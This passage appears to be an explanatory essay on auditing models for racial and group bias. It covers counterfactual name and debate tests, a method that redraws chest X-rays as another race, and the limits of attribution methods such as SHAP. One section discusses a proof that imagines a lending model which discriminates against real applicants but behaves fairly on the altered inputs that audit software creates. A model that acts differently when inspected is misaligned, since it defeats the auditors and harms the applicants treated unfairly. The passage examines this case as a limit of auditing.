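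Such tests become harder to interpret as the number of signals grows. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman performed Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This reaction may not show that Clinton's gender hadn't hurt her, because people may judge the same smile differently in a man and a woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less. If every gesture needs adjusting in this way, it is unclear what the test measures.

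A pair test that changes one name in a short profile is close to the Royals case, while a model that scores video interviews would be closer to the debate. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causes. An auditor who takes this view can still report that changing the names shifted the hiring model's acceptance rate by 5 points.

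### X-rays redrawn as another race

With images, software has to decide what a change of race would alter. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a method for testing whether diagnostic networks depend on race. It assumes that every X-ray has the form

x = g(a, z)

where a is the patient's race and z stands for everything else, such as anatomy and imaging conditions, which the researchers assume to be independent of race. One network compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers. A second adjusts the numbers until they carry as little information about race as possible. A generator then redraws the X-ray with a chosen race label, and a statistical test compares the diagnoses for the different versions.

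A race classifier's AUC for separating X-rays of White and Black patients fell from 0.98 to 0.56 after the researchers converted one group's images. But the assumption that z is independent of race also affects what else changes in the image.

Suppose 30% of patients in group 1 and 20% in group 0 have an enlarged heart. Heart size then carries some information about the group, so z cannot include it directly, but z can include how a patient's heart size ranks within their own group. A patient whose heart is larger than 75% of those in their group has an enlarged heart in group 1 but not in group 0. Redrawing this patient from group 1 as a member of group 0 would remove the enlarged heart along with the signs of race. A network that responded only to heart size would change its diagnosis, and the test would count this as dependence on race.

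A generator that kept the heart the same size would avoid this error but leave a clue to race in z. The same choice arises for imaging conditions. In the Boston collection, hospital staff took X-rays from the front more often for White patients than for Black ones, which conflicts with the assumption of independence. The generator could change or keep the apparent viewpoint, and "the same patient, but of another race" would mean something different in each case.

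The researchers recognise that the generator may fail to separate race from other information or may add details that look like disease, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the images. Their check for artefacts used only healthy patients, so it could not show whether the redrawing preserves signs of disease.

On synthetic data with known answers, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models, but also 22.0% of models that depended little or not at all on the attribute. On real X-rays, the figures were about 96% and 15%. No one knows how much the networks trained on real X-rays actually depend on race, so the researchers estimated it from the generator's own representation of the images. The X-ray figures therefore mainly show that the test agrees with the generator, which could happen even if the generator made the wrong changes to the images.

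### What attribution methods cannot supply

Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying that its reasoning is fair. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same range of explanations whatever their group. They claim that these methods can produce identical explanations for a fair model and an unfair one. In their proof, they imagine a model that treats real applicants unfairly but behaves like a fair one on the altered applications that explanation software creates.

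The proof shows that an audit can miss behaviour on inputs it never tries, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. If the lending model took both group and postcode as inputs, there would be only four possible applications, and an auditor could try them all. With a larger model, an auditor who also ran real applications might notice the deception. The proof also fits poorly with the definition. The definition concerns only the explanations, so two models that receive the same explanation for every applicant must either both meet it or both fail it.

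Popoola and Sheppard also say that SHAP divides credit between a protected attribute and its proxies even when the model does not receive the attribute. That is true of conditional SHAP scores but not of interventional ones. Interventional scores can sometimes show that a model uses a proxy, as they did for the lending model's postcode.

No attribution score can show why the proxy is related to the group, and Popoola and Sheppard are right that explaining this relationship requires causal assumptions. A readable model, which they suggest could do better, would not explain it either, because the lending model is already as readable as a model can be.

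*A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) requires the model, a mapping from concepts that people understand to the model's inputs, and a causal model of how those concepts affect one another. It also distinguishes the causes of a prediction from the causes of the thing being predicted. For example, a postcode can cause a lender's model to predict that someone will not repay, even if living there has no effect on repayment.

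When the causal model is only partly known, their framework can give a range instead of a single answer. If group affects postcode and nothing affects both, the refused applicant's chance of approval as a member of group 1 must be between 89% and 100%. But the framework assumes no hidden common causes. If home town affects both group and postcode but the auditor leaves it out, the true figure could be 0%.
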